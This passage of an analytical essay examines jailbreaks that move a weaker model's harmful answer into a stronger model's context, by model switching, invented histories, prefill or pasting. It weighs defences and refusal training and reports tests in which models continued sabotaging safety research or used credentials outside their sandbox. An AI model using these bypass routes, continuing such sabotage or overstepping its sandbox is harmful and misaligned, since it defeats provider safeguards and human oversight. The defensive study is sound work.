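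Google had made the same change earlier. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental, Google's *Use the Gemini web app* said that a chat could only use one model and that switching would start a new chat. Li later reported in *Gemini redesign moves model switcher into the prompt bar* that users could change the model for their next prompt within the same conversation. In January 2026, Google added a faster way to switch on the web, where users can type @ and pick Fast, Thinking or Pro, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets faster model switching from @-menu* (2026). Subscribers who reach a usage limit can also continue their chats on the small Flash-Lite model, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*.

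ChatGPT has let users switch models within a chat since at least the arrival of GPT-5. BGR's *Don't Like ChatGPT 5?* explained how to turn on a menu of older models and use one to continue an existing chat. Grok also allowed switching when Blair checked in late 2025. Two of the four services that Blair compared had therefore once barred such switches but later allowed them.

Users have good reasons to dislike a rule against switching models mid-chat. In *Cannot switch between models during an ongoing chat*, a user of the programming tool Cursor complained of having to pay for an expensive model to do simple tasks. GitHub (2025) suggested switching in the other direction, to a more powerful model, when stuck on a complex problem. It also gave its Copilot chat a retry button that regenerates a reply with another model while keeping all the earlier context. A provider would have to enforce the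 rule on that kind of button as well as in the model selector.

Users may also be able to get around the rule by copying a conversation. When Cursor stopped some users from switching models, a reply in *Switching models is unavailable in this conversation* suggested forking the chat and choosing a different model in the copy, which kept the context. Claude can search a user's past chats, so a user might also open a new chat with the stronger model and ask it to find the older model's answer. To enforce the rule fully, a provider would have to apply it to copies, retries and searches as well as the model menu.

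### Moving only to a less capable model after a warning

A milder rule would apply only after a classifier has flagged something in the conversation, which could then move to a less capable model but not back to a more capable one. The Claude app partly does this, because after a fallback it stays on Opus until the user switches back. OpenAI came closer with GPT-5.3-Codex by requiring users whose accounts it had moved to GPT-5.2 to verify their identity to get the stronger model back.

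Anthropic's developer interface already has another rule that depends on direction, in its advisor tool, which lets one model get guidance from another while it works. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, any model that can use the tool can have Fable 5.2 as its advisor, but Fable 5.2 can have only itself or Mythos 5.2. The notes don't give a security reason for this, but the interface can evidently restrict which models influence which others, and a provider could extend such a rule to the visible conversation.

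The rule would mainly catch attackers who try the stronger model first, trigger a fallback, and then take the substitute's answer back to the stronger model. It would do little against someone who starts with the older model. If that model has a classifier, the attack starts only if the classifier lets the harmful answer through, so the provider may have no warning to act on.

It would also make false alarms more harmful, because one mistake would affect the rest of the conversation. If each message has a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, a conversation of 40 messages has about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.995^40). People doing long pieces of work would be the most likely to lose the stronger model, and they probably need it most. A provider could reduce the harm by letting users appeal or by lifting the restriction once they delete the flagged material, but deletion would need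 care.

### Removing, summarising or labelling earlier answers

The service could allow the switch but change what the stronger model receives. The most thorough option is to delete everything the previous model wrote. This stops the older answer from influencing the new model, but removes most of the benefit of staying in the same conversation. In *Changing models mid chat DESTROYS YOUR PROJECT*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that after a switch lost the chat history, the new model used a huge number of tokens to read the whole project and still couldn't identify what the user had been working on.

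Deleting only part of the history can make a jailbreak easier. GPT-4.1 became more compliant when Miao and colleagues deleted a blunt request but kept the answer to it. A service that trims old user messages to save space, or lets users delete them one by one, could therefore remove the text that would have made the stronger model refuse. A service that deletes messages should delete each request together with its answer.

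Summaries disrupt users less. Anthropic recommends that developers shorten long conversations by replacing the earlier turns with one summary, and says this works about as well as more elaborate methods for most tasks. The Claude app has summarised the earlier parts of very long chats since November 2025. A provider could also summarise the conversation at each model switch, which would probably weaken the older model's influence, as it did in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

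However, a good summary keeps the important details, which in a switching attack are the harmful ones. It may also describe a forbidden request in calmer words than the user did, which could make the stronger model less likely to refuse. Anthropic's interface lets developers write their own instructions for the summary, so an attacker with API access could tell the summarizing model to keep the details they need. That model could refuse to include dangerous material, but then the safeguard depends on its judgement. Nobody appears to have measured how often a model refuses after reading a summary of a harmful conversation instead of the conversation itself.

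The easiest change is to keep every answer but label it with the name of the model that wrote it, as Anthropic's interface already does when it falls back to another model. But labels alone may do little. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, recognising that a turn wasn't their own hardly helped Claude models resist it. A model would probably have to learn how to use the labels before they made much difference.

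### Checking the conversation before the stronger model answers

Opus 4.8 may be allowed to answer a question that Fable's classifiers would block, because Anthropic considers the same request more dangerous when a more capable model answers it. If the user then switches to Fable, the service needs to judge the whole conversation again by Fable's standard, because passing Opus's safeguards is little evidence that Fable should continue it.

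Anthropic's classifiers for Fable already do something like this, since they check everything the model reads. An attacker can make the last message look innocent, but the classifiers also check the older model's answer. Checking everything together also helps when neither part looks dangerous by itself. "Make this more precise" is a harmless request, and a list of reaction conditions may be ordinary chemistry, but together they may be harmful if the conversation began with a question about poison.

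How much this helps depends on how strongly the classifier's errors are correlated across retries. In the earlier invented example, the stronger model continues 30% of the time after reading a harmful answer. Suppose the older model has already answered and a classifier misses 10% of such conversations. If its errors were independent, an attacker who retried the last message ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.3)^10, or about 26%. In practice, the classifier's output would probably change little between retries, because most of the text stays the same. If the output never changed, the probability would be 0.1 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 10%.

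The attacker can get around this by going back to the older model for a different answer. With ten different answers, and ten retries for each one that gets past the classifier, the chance of at least one success rises to about 64%. A classifier that catches nine conversations in ten is therefore a serious obstacle to a casual attacker, but not to a persistent one unless the provider also limits how often people can try.

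Published tests of the best-defended services suggest they do much better than this, at least on the subjects their developers care most about. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its classifier against Amazon's technique is one example. FAR.AI's broader leaderboard tests used several hundred thousand prompts and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a jailbreak for hacking cost only $24 for Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models.

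The leaderboard results are for whole services, including refusal training, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed. FAR.AI also warns that its headline prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

A skilled attacker can also defeat layers of classifiers one at a time. In one experiment, researchers included a jailbreak for the input filter in their request and asked the model to repeat a second jailbreak aimed at the output filter. The combination succeeded 71% of the time, while a leading conventional attack never got past the same filters. A classifier that checks the request and the answer together should be more likely to detect this attack than two filters that each check only one of them.

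These checks sometimes block honest users by mistake, and such false alarms are harder to escape when the classifier reads the whole conversation. A harmless passage that triggers a block remains in the conversation and may trigger another one after the next message. If a nurse discusses a toxin early in a chat, Fable could also decline to format a table at the end of it.

### The same filter around every model

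A provider could also apply its strictest classifier to every model in the selector. This would make it harder to get a harmful answer from the older model, which is the first step of the attack. It would also protect against an attacker who is satisfied with that answer and never switches.

Anthropic deliberately gives its models different safeguards, matched to what each model can do, but the differences have been narrowing. According to Anthropic's *Conversation management*, there is now a help article on why Claude switches models in conversations with Sonnet 5.5, as there already was for the Opus and Fable models. Automatic switching therefore now applies to a model in the middle of Anthropic's range.

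The main difficulty with a uniform filter is that it would undermine fallbacks. Anthropic can block many harmless biology questions to Fable because Opus 5 usually answers them instead. If Opus 5 had the same filter, those questions would be blocked there too, and the user would get no answer. The provider would then have to accept many more refusals or make the filter less strict for every model, including the most capable one.

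A compromise would be to use the same filter only for requests that are dangerous whichever model answers them. Checking the conversation again when the user switches models covers much of the remaining risk, since it applies the strict standard only when a more capable model is about to answer. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards proposes a similar minimum for the whole industry. It lists attacks that every leading model should withstand, using only defences that at least one developer already runs.

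Companies that buy access for their employees can add their own uniform filter. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let Claude Enterprise customers hold every employee's prompt until the company's own security server allows or rejects it, and the feature left beta in October. The filter covers the chat app, Cowork and Claude Code. This helps a company control its staff, but it doesn't protect anyone from a customer who doesn't want to filter their own requests.

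### Prefill and invented histories

Developers who use an API can write the earlier turns themselves, so rules about the selector don't affect them. Anthropic began to narrow this freedom on 5 February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which doesn't let developers write the start of the model's reply (prefill). It suggested that they instead describe the style they want in the system instructions or use structured outputs, which force a reply into a set format such as JSON.

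Most developers probably lost little, but some programs broke. *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes sessions with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the programming tool Antigravity that ran normally for several turns and then crashed. The user who posted it suspected that the tool had accidentally left an assistant message at the end of the history. The session had used 130 paid credits before it crashed and had produced nothing useful.

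Rejecting prefill in new models did not change the older ones. In October 2026, Anthropic warned developers that code written for Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5 because the newer model rejects prefill, which implies that Haiku 4.5 still accepted it. An attacker could therefore use prefill to get a harmful answer from the older model, then send that answer to a newer one as an ordinary assistant turn. Protecting only new models leaves much the same weakness as offering an old model in a selector.

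To stop invented assistant turns altogether, a provider would have to store the conversation on its own servers or recognise its own models' replies. Anthropic has started to offer both, for other purposes. Since 2 November 2026, developers have been able to use message threads, in which Anthropic's servers hold the conversation and the developer sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after the last request. Threads make requests smaller and replies faster, but they are optional, so an attacker can still send the full history.

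Anthropic also signs some of what its models write. It ties thinking blocks to the earlier conversation, as described above, and since September it has signed the summaries that its interface produces on request. But it doesn't sign ordinary replies, and the interface accepts an edited history if the developer removes the thinking blocks first.

A signature on each reply could close this gap. In outline, the provider would compute

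*σ* = *MAC*(*K*, account ‖ model ‖ earlier turns ‖ reply),

where *MAC* is a message authentication code, a short code that only someone with the secret key *K* can produce. As with the tag on a thinking block, any change to the reply or the earlier turns would make the code invalid. The older model's answer would still pass this check in a switching attack, but the code would confirm which model had written it, so the provider could apply its rules on switching to API users too.

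Restricting developer-written assistant turns would inconvenience developers who write them for good reasons. Many use invented exchanges to show a model the kind of reply they want. Others bring in conversations from another company's model or correct a mistake in an earlier answer. They could put the same material in a user message or the system instructions instead, although an attacker could also do this.

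### Fewer weak models in the menu

Retiring a model removes it as a target for everyone. Blair's original example stopped working in ChatGPT when OpenAI dropped GPT-4o, though OpenAI didn't present the retirement as a security measure. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people liked in it, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

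Low usage is also a good security reason to retire a model. A model that almost nobody chooses provides little benefit to ordinary users, yet an attacker can select it as easily as any other. If it is the least robust model on the menu, withdrawing it removes a large part of the risk and affects few users.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, existing GPT-4o chats were switched to newer models, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.1 chats likewise moved to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A user who had persuaded GPT-4o to give a harmful answer in 2025 could therefore reopen the chat and continue it with a stronger model. Retiring a model prevents it from giving new harmful answers, but only a check of the whole conversation deals with those already in the chat.

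Models similar to a retired one can also stay in the service. ChatGPT's voice mode uses a base model similar to GPT-4o's, and OpenAI left voice mode unchanged when it retired the text version of GPT-4o. In the documented switching attempt from October 2025, the user persuaded GPT-4o in a voice conversation before moving to text, so retiring the text version might not have prevented that first step.

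Businesses often keep access to older models for longer. They could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, and OpenAI lets workspaces turn some older models back on for a limited period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Models also tend to last longer in developer interfaces than in chat apps. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the Claude selector on 16 January 2026, but developers could use Opus 4 until 15 June and Opus 4.1 until 5 August. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API after removing it entirely from ChatGPT.

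Anthropic has since retired several models that could have been easy targets, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which a single jailbreak template had defeated on every request. That model left Anthropic's API on 19 February 2026, nearly four months after Anthropic announced the date. Such notice periods give developers time to move their software, but a provider that honors them can't quickly remove a model that turns out to be weak, so a stricter classifier is the faster remedy.

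OpenAI still offers older models alongside GPT-6. This is less risky than it was in 2025 if the older models are well defended. Newer models are sometimes easier to jailbreak, so a provider would do better to retire models based on jailbreak test results rather than release date.

A menu can contain weak settings as well as weak models. Some models are easier to jailbreak when they don't think before answering. In the Claude app, users can no longer turn off thinking for Opus 5 or the models released since, though they can still lower the effort level, which makes the model think less. Company administrators can also remove particular models from their employees' menus.

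### Acting against accounts

A provider can also look at what an account does over time, whereas every defence described so far examines a single conversation. An attacker who needs twenty attempts leaves twenty records, even if each looks unremarkable. FAR.AI describes the attacker's search as a race, in which they may find a vulnerable model, give up, or attract enough attention for a security team to catch them.

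The earlier invented classifier, which misses 10% of harmful answers, shows why this matters. An attacker with ten different answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. If the provider suspends the account as soon as the classifier has blocked three, the chance falls to about 26%, because the attacker gets fewer tries against the same classifier.

This works only if new accounts are hard to get. With four accounts, the same attacker's chance returns to about 71%. Anthropic says distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. It also says it sees the most abuse of this kind from new accounts, so it applied its checks on edited histories to those first. Identity checks, payment requirements and lower limits for new customers all make extra accounts harder to get or less useful, but they inconvenience honest people and exclude some of them.

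API customers are a different problem, because one account may serve thousands of people. If one user of a company's chatbot attempts a jailbreak, suspending the company would cut off all its other users. On 20 October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a company identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer alone. The scheme depends on the company identifying its customers accurately, so it won't expose a company that is itself the attacker.

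Providers also need records to find patterns across chats. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable models, and normally doesn't offer them to customers who want nothing stored. With these records, it could connect a harmful answer in one chat with a follow-up in another days later. Storing chats reduces privacy, however, and customers with strict confidentiality rules may be unable to use the most capable models.

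Suspensions can be mistaken too. OpenAI says that its safeguards against misuse occasionally lead to a temporary restriction, and that ChatGPT notifies the user when this happens. A temporary limit is a sensible first response to a few suspicious messages, because a user who is restricted by mistake loses access for hours rather than losing their account.

### Pasting the answer into a new chat

All these defences are limited because a user can copy a harmful answer, paste it into a new conversation with the strongest model and ask for a better version. The answer may come from an old chat, another company's model, or an open-weight model that someone has modified not to refuse. The user never switches models within the conversation, so rules about switching don't apply.

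The stronger model then receives the answer as the user's text, which made little difference to single answers in one experiment but a large difference to longer conversations in another. How much the selector helps an attacker therefore depends on this difference. Let *a* and *c* be the chances that the older model complies and that the stronger one continues, as before. Let *a*′ be the chance of getting a harmful answer from the easiest model available anywhere, and *c*′ the chance that the stronger model continues from pasted text. Switching within the service gives the attacker an advantage only if

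*a* × *c* > *a*′ × *c*′.

With the invented values used earlier, the left side is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. An open-weight model that never refuses has an *a*′ of 1. If pasting reduces the stronger model's willingness as little as it did for Miao and colleagues' single answers, *c*′ is about 0.29 and pasting works slightly better than switching. A perfect rule against switching would then gain the provider nothing against an attacker who knows how to run an open model. If the reduction is as large as it was for the most harmful answers in *ContextualJailbreak*, *c*′ is about 0.10 and switching works more than twice as well as pasting, so the rule would remove the attacker's better option.

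Unlike switching, pasting requires access to a model outside the service, and that model's answer may be less accurate than one from the service's own models. But copying text takes seconds, and plenty of people can download a model. A defence that only prevents switching mostly stops people who haven't thought of pasting or don't want to make the effort.

Classifiers that read the whole conversation still work on pasted text if they apply the same standard to the user's text as to the model's. Account monitoring also works, because repeated attempts still come from the same account unless the attacker has several. The only other protection left is the stronger model's own refusal. A signed history, a ban on prefill and the retirement of older models don't protect against text pasted into a user's message.

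A provider might be able to recognise some pasted answers as its own. Anthropic puts a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can detect, in the text of several models, including Fable 5.1 and, since November 2026, the older Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In principle, the service could look for this pattern in a user's message and treat the marked passage like an earlier assistant turn. This use does not appear in the release notes. The check would miss answers from open-weight models, and paraphrasing the text would probably weaken the pattern.

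Even a perfect classifier would find little to flag in some attacks that combine models. *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (2025) describes an attacker who wants a malicious program that a weak model can't write and a frontier model refuses to write. The attacker has the weak model invent harmless, related tasks and the frontier model solve them. The weak model then uses those solutions as examples to write the malicious program.

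The experiments used three Claude 3 models and the image generator DALL-E 3 as the frontier models, and six open models as the weaker ones. The combinations produced malicious scripts, vulnerable code, manipulative posts and explicit images at much higher rates than either kind of model did alone. In the switching attack, the harmful answer enters the stronger model's transcript, where a classifier can detect it. When models are combined this way, the stronger model receives only ordinary questions, so refusing more often or checking the conversation more carefully would not help much. An account monitor would have to detect a pattern across requests that are individually harmless.

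An attacker can use any model they can reach, including ones that the provider doesn't run and can't withdraw, so "the weakest selectable model" is too narrow a description of what limits a service's security. FAR.AI's version of the argument, which covers the whole market, fits better. The selector still matters where a genuine assistant turn is more effective than pasted text, and for attackers who have no other source of harmful text. Removing weak models from the selector is worthwhile, but the provider's most capable model still has to withstand harmful text from outside the service.

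The table shows how the defences affect four ways of getting a harmful answer into the stronger model's context. A user can switch models with the selector, a router can switch them automatically, an API caller can supply an invented assistant turn, or a user can paste the answer into a message.

| Defence | Selector | Router | Supplied history | Pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per conversation | Stops it, if copies and retries follow the rule | Stops it, if the router follows the rule | No effect | No effect |
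| No return to a stronger model after a warning | Stops it only in flagged conversations | Stops it only in flagged conversations | No effect if the caller can start again | No effect |
| Deleting earlier answers at a switch | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Summarising earlier answers at a switch | May weaken it | May weaken it | No effect | No effect |
| Labelling earlier answers | Probably little effect without training | Probably little effect without training | No effect | No effect |
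| Checking the whole conversation by the answering model's standard | Stops what the classifier recognises | Stops what the classifier recognises | Stops what the classifier recognises | Stops what the classifier recognises |
| The same filter around every model | Makes the first answer harder to get | Makes the first answer harder to get | No added effect | No effect if the answer comes from elsewhere |
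| Refusing prefill | No effect | No effect | Stops unfinished replies only | No effect |
| Holding or signing the history | No effect by itself | No effect by itself | Stops it, if compulsory | No effect |
| Retiring less robust models | Removes those targets | Removes those targets | No effect | No effect if the answer comes from elsewhere |
| Acting against accounts | Limits attempts | Limits attempts | Limits attempts | Limits attempts |

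## Training models to refuse after earlier compliance

No change to the service can keep every harmful answer from reaching the stronger model, so the model also has to refuse after reading one. In the earlier calculation, *c* is the chance that the stronger model continues another model's harmful answer, and *b* is the chance that it complies in a new chat. Training should lower *c* to *b*. The attacker would then gain nothing by switching models, because *a* × *b* is never more than *b*.

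To refuse after earlier compliance, the model still has to use the earlier answer to work out what the user's follow-up refers to, without treating that answer as permission.

### Harmful openings that turn into refusals

Qi and colleagues traced shallow refusal to a gap in the training examples, then tried filling the gap. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and a refusal that interrupts it, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further on these examples, together with harmless requests and the model's own original answers to them. The training minimised

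0.2 × *E*[−log *P*(*r* | *x*, *h*₁…*hₖ*)] + 0.8 × *E*[−log *P*(*y*′ | *x*′)].

Here *x* is the harmful request, *h*₁ to *hₖ* are the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and *r* is the refusal. Half of the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The first term is large when the model is unlikely to refuse. If the model refuses 10% of the time after a harmful opening, −log *P* is 2.3, and if it refuses 95% of the time, −log *P* is 0.05. The second term, with harmless requests *x*′ and answers *y*′, discourages changes to the model's other behaviour.

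Before this training, prefills of 5 to 40 tokens worked on 42% to 57% of requests, and afterwards they worked on 3% to 5%. The training helped less against an attack that searches for an effective string of tokens to add to the request. On one set of requests, that attack's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0%.

The training made the model slightly less useful in a general test, where judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. *Any-Depth Alignment* later measured needless refusals in a Gemma 2 model with the same kind of training. That model refused 12.8% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 14.0% for the original.

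### Longer harmful answers

The training examples contained at most 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but an older model's answer can run to a thousand. When *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a Gemma 2 model that had this training with 500-token prefills, the model refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Without the training, it almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The test counted only stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would have missed a model that switched to harmless content without using one.

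Two newer methods choose the training examples differently. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes searching for the partial answer most likely to make the current model continue harmfully, then training the model to refuse from that point. As the model improves, the search has to find harder cases. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) trains the model on harmful openings while randomly removing its internal refusal signal, so that it has to learn to refuse even when an attack has suppressed that signal.

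The new assistant header that follows a switch may make refusal easier. When *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted one after 500 harmful tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%. But the test didn't include the harmless-looking follow-up that the user sends in a switching attack. Miao and colleagues' attack had both a new header and a follow-up, and it still succeeded on most requests.

A provider could train on the switching situation directly by minimising −log *P*(*r* | *x*, *a*, *u*), where *a* is now the older model's complete answer and *u* is the follow-up. The training data would also need examples where the model should help, such as one where the user drops the harmful subject and asks for a recipe. Otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything after one bad turn. Nobody appears to have published results for exactly this training.

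### Stopping partway through an answer

A model that starts to comply could still stop when it reaches the harmful details. This would help after a user switches models, because an innocent-sounding follow-up may not trigger the new model's usual refusal at the start. Stopping late offers less protection if the app displays text as the model writes it, unless the app removes what the user has already seen.

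In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) studied harmful requests that end in an unfinished sentence. Models tended to complete the sentence with harmful content and refuse only afterwards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to break off immediately, even if this left the sentence ungrammatical. The training examples covered three of nine kinds of unfinished sentence.

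The training clearly reduced attack success for only one of the three kinds. Attack success rose for most of the kinds left out of the training. The model had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to harmful continuations in general. On Qwen3-4B, the same training made the model refuse sooner but increased attack success and degraded its writing. Kim, Park and Choi suggest that the training conflicted with Qwen's tendency to reinterpret a harmful request as a safe one instead of refusing outright.

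A different approach, which strengthens the activity of neurons associated with ending a sentence, had some success. Doubling this activity produced more immediate refusals, but quadrupling it made the model write about unrelated things.

### Training the model's reasoning

A reasoning model can consider a request before it answers, but its reasoning can go wrong early. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models continue the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about 313 harmful requests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe answers 72% of the time on its own, but only 35% of the time when it continued the reasoning of a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. Conversely, the weaker model's safe answers rose from 14% to 51% when it continued the Qwen model's reasoning.

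One remedy is to train the model on harmful requests paired with reasoning that applies safety rules and usually ends in a refusal. Peng and colleagues found that one such method, STAR, reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on a small Llama model from 75.6% to 24.5%. It also lowered the model's helpfulness score on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 90.4% to 78.4%.

RECAP trains the model to recover from bad reasoning. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models often refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful requests, the model had to continue 500 words of another model's harmful reasoning, and for half of the harmless ones, it had to continue reasoning that was much too cautious.

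The model then produced several replies from the same starting point. Each received a reward *R* based only on the final answer, and the training adjusted the model according to the reply's advantage,

*A* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four replies refuses a harmful request and the others comply, the refusal gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The refusal then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the refusal more likely and the others less likely. Training adjusts the probabilities of only the words the model wrote itself, so the model never learns to produce the harmful reasoning it was given.

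The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests. The first three rows show how often the models gave harmful answers, and the last shows how helpful they were on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Test | Llama 8B: original | Ordinary training | RECAP | Qwen 14B: original | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 42.2% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 31.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
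| After harmful reasoning | 55.0% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 50.8% | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 75.6% | 27.1% | 11.3% | 65.6% | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Helpfulness | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

Ordinary training made the Qwen model refuse 99% of direct requests, but it gave harmful answers to a fifth of requests when it started from harmful reasoning. RECAP nearly closed this gap without making either model less helpful, probably because the training punished excessive caution as well as compliance. The protection also held when attackers replaced all of the reasoning, or put the harmful reasoning back after the model had recovered from it. After three rounds of the second attack, the Llama model still gave safe answers 97.4% of the time.

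When every harmful request in training came with harmful reasoning, the model didn't learn to start reasoning safely by itself. When the supplied reasoning was already safe, the model did worse than with ordinary training, because it could earn the reward just by continuing that reasoning. A Qwen model given harmful reasoning from a small, unrelated Llama model did about as well as one given harmful reasoning from a related model, which suggests that a provider could reuse one collection of bad examples for several models.

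RECAP's results concern small models and reasoning, while a switching attack leaves a finished answer in the transcript. If similar training reduced *c* by the same factor as RECAP did relative to ordinary training, *c* would fall from the invented value of 0.3 to about 0.02 or 0.03. In the earlier example, switching helps the attacker only if *c* is above 0.025, so training this effective would remove most or all of the advantage of switching.

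### Continued harmful conversations in system cards

Anthropic tests how its models respond to harmful earlier turns. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an automated audit with about 2,900 investigations of each model. Another AI model plays the user and can insert harmful assistant turns that the tested model never wrote. A third model scores how badly the tested model behaves afterwards. Anthropic calls the result "full-turn prefill susceptibility", although the inserted turns are finished.

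Mythos 5 scored about as badly on this measure as the older, smaller Sonnet 4.6, and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The measure is an average severity score across many kinds of bad behaviour, so it can't be converted into *c*. It also applies to the model without Fable's classifiers. In a smaller set of tests with the classifiers on, more than half of the conversations with Fable 5 fell back to Opus, and Fable seemed less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8.

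The same card includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute that comes closer to measuring *b* and *c* for a single model. The institute tested whether models working as AI research agents would sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 never did so unprompted. But when an invented history showed that it had already begun the sabotage, it actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the cases where Mythos 5 continued and the history included reasoning, its own reasoning didn't match its actions 69% of the time.

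Here *b* is close to zero and *c* is 14%, although the harm is sabotage by an agent, not an answer to a user's request. A model can therefore look safe in fresh conversations and still continue something harmful. The institute cautions that the models could tell these tests from real use when asked, so they might behave differently in real use. Anthropic considers the result neither fully new nor actively dangerous.

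In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

### Whether more capable models will resist by themselves

The disagreement under Blair's post is partly about training. The commenter who expected reasoning to fix the problem saw it as an ordinary gap in the training data, and thought reinforcement learning on transcripts with more changes of context would probably help too. The commenter who pointed to carefully crafted noise thought it was a mistake to expect intelligence to protect a model the way it might protect a person. Blair replied that manipulation interferes with almost any goal, so a future model with stable goals would have a reason to resist it.

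RECAP is good evidence for broader training data, but the evidence for reasoning alone is mixed. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage even at a very high reasoning effort setting. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, thinking reduced successful attacks on Sonnet 4.6 in coding tasks from 45.3% to 12.7% of attempts, but attacks on Opus 4.8 in browser tasks succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it.

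Greater capability doesn't reliably protect a model. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, yet it was more likely to continue harmful histories than its predecessor. Larger open models were little better protected against prefill attacks than smaller ones, and Struppek and colleagues found that the larger models in one family of Qwen reasoning models were more vulnerable.

Changing a model's safeguards can greatly affect how well it resists attack. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of hacking tasks with its normal safeguards. In a public competition, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 safeguards similar to Fable's, and about 100,000 attempts produced only two successful jailbreaks, each for a single task. The attackers and conditions also differed, but so large a gap is hard to explain without the change in safeguards.

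The sceptical commenter is right that attacks using unusual or optimised text can still work after this kind of training. Searching for an effective string of tokens still succeeded against the RECAP-trained Llama model 11.9% of the time, down from 69.8% for the original. The UK institute also took only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions despite its safeguards. But switching attacks use ordinary conversation, which developers can generate in large quantities for training. These attacks could therefore become much less effective long before models resist every kind of jailbreak.

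Blair's idea about stable goals is harder to test with current models. The sabotage results suggest that if a model infers its goals partly from what it seems to have done already, staying consistent could lead it to continue the harm. Stable goals would prevent this only if they were strong enough to override a misleading history.

### Why older models may not get the same training

A provider can add this training to its next model while training and testing that model. Adding it to an older model means repeating the tests and possibly disrupting software that depends on the model's present behaviour. The extra training can be small, since Qi and colleagues used only 256 examples, but the provider can't assume that it will work the same way on every model. The training by Kim, Park and Choi helped Llama in some cases and made Qwen worse.

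Improvements therefore tend to come with new models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of whether models would use credentials or files outside their permitted environment. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Anthropic still needs some older models, because Fable 5.2 falls back to them.

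Training only the newest model can still stop the most dangerous switches, because the last step of those attacks takes place on that model. It doesn't stop switches between two older models, such as from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and it doesn't change *a*, the chance of getting the first harmful answer.

Some protections don't require retraining the model. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the Claude app's system message improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, and a provider can add such instructions to an older model too. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts an assistant header at intervals and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity there. This method stopped nearly all harmful answers, even after prefills of 2,500 tokens, and rarely interrupted harmless ones. The provider trains only the small classifier, so the older model would keep answering ordinary requests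 as before.
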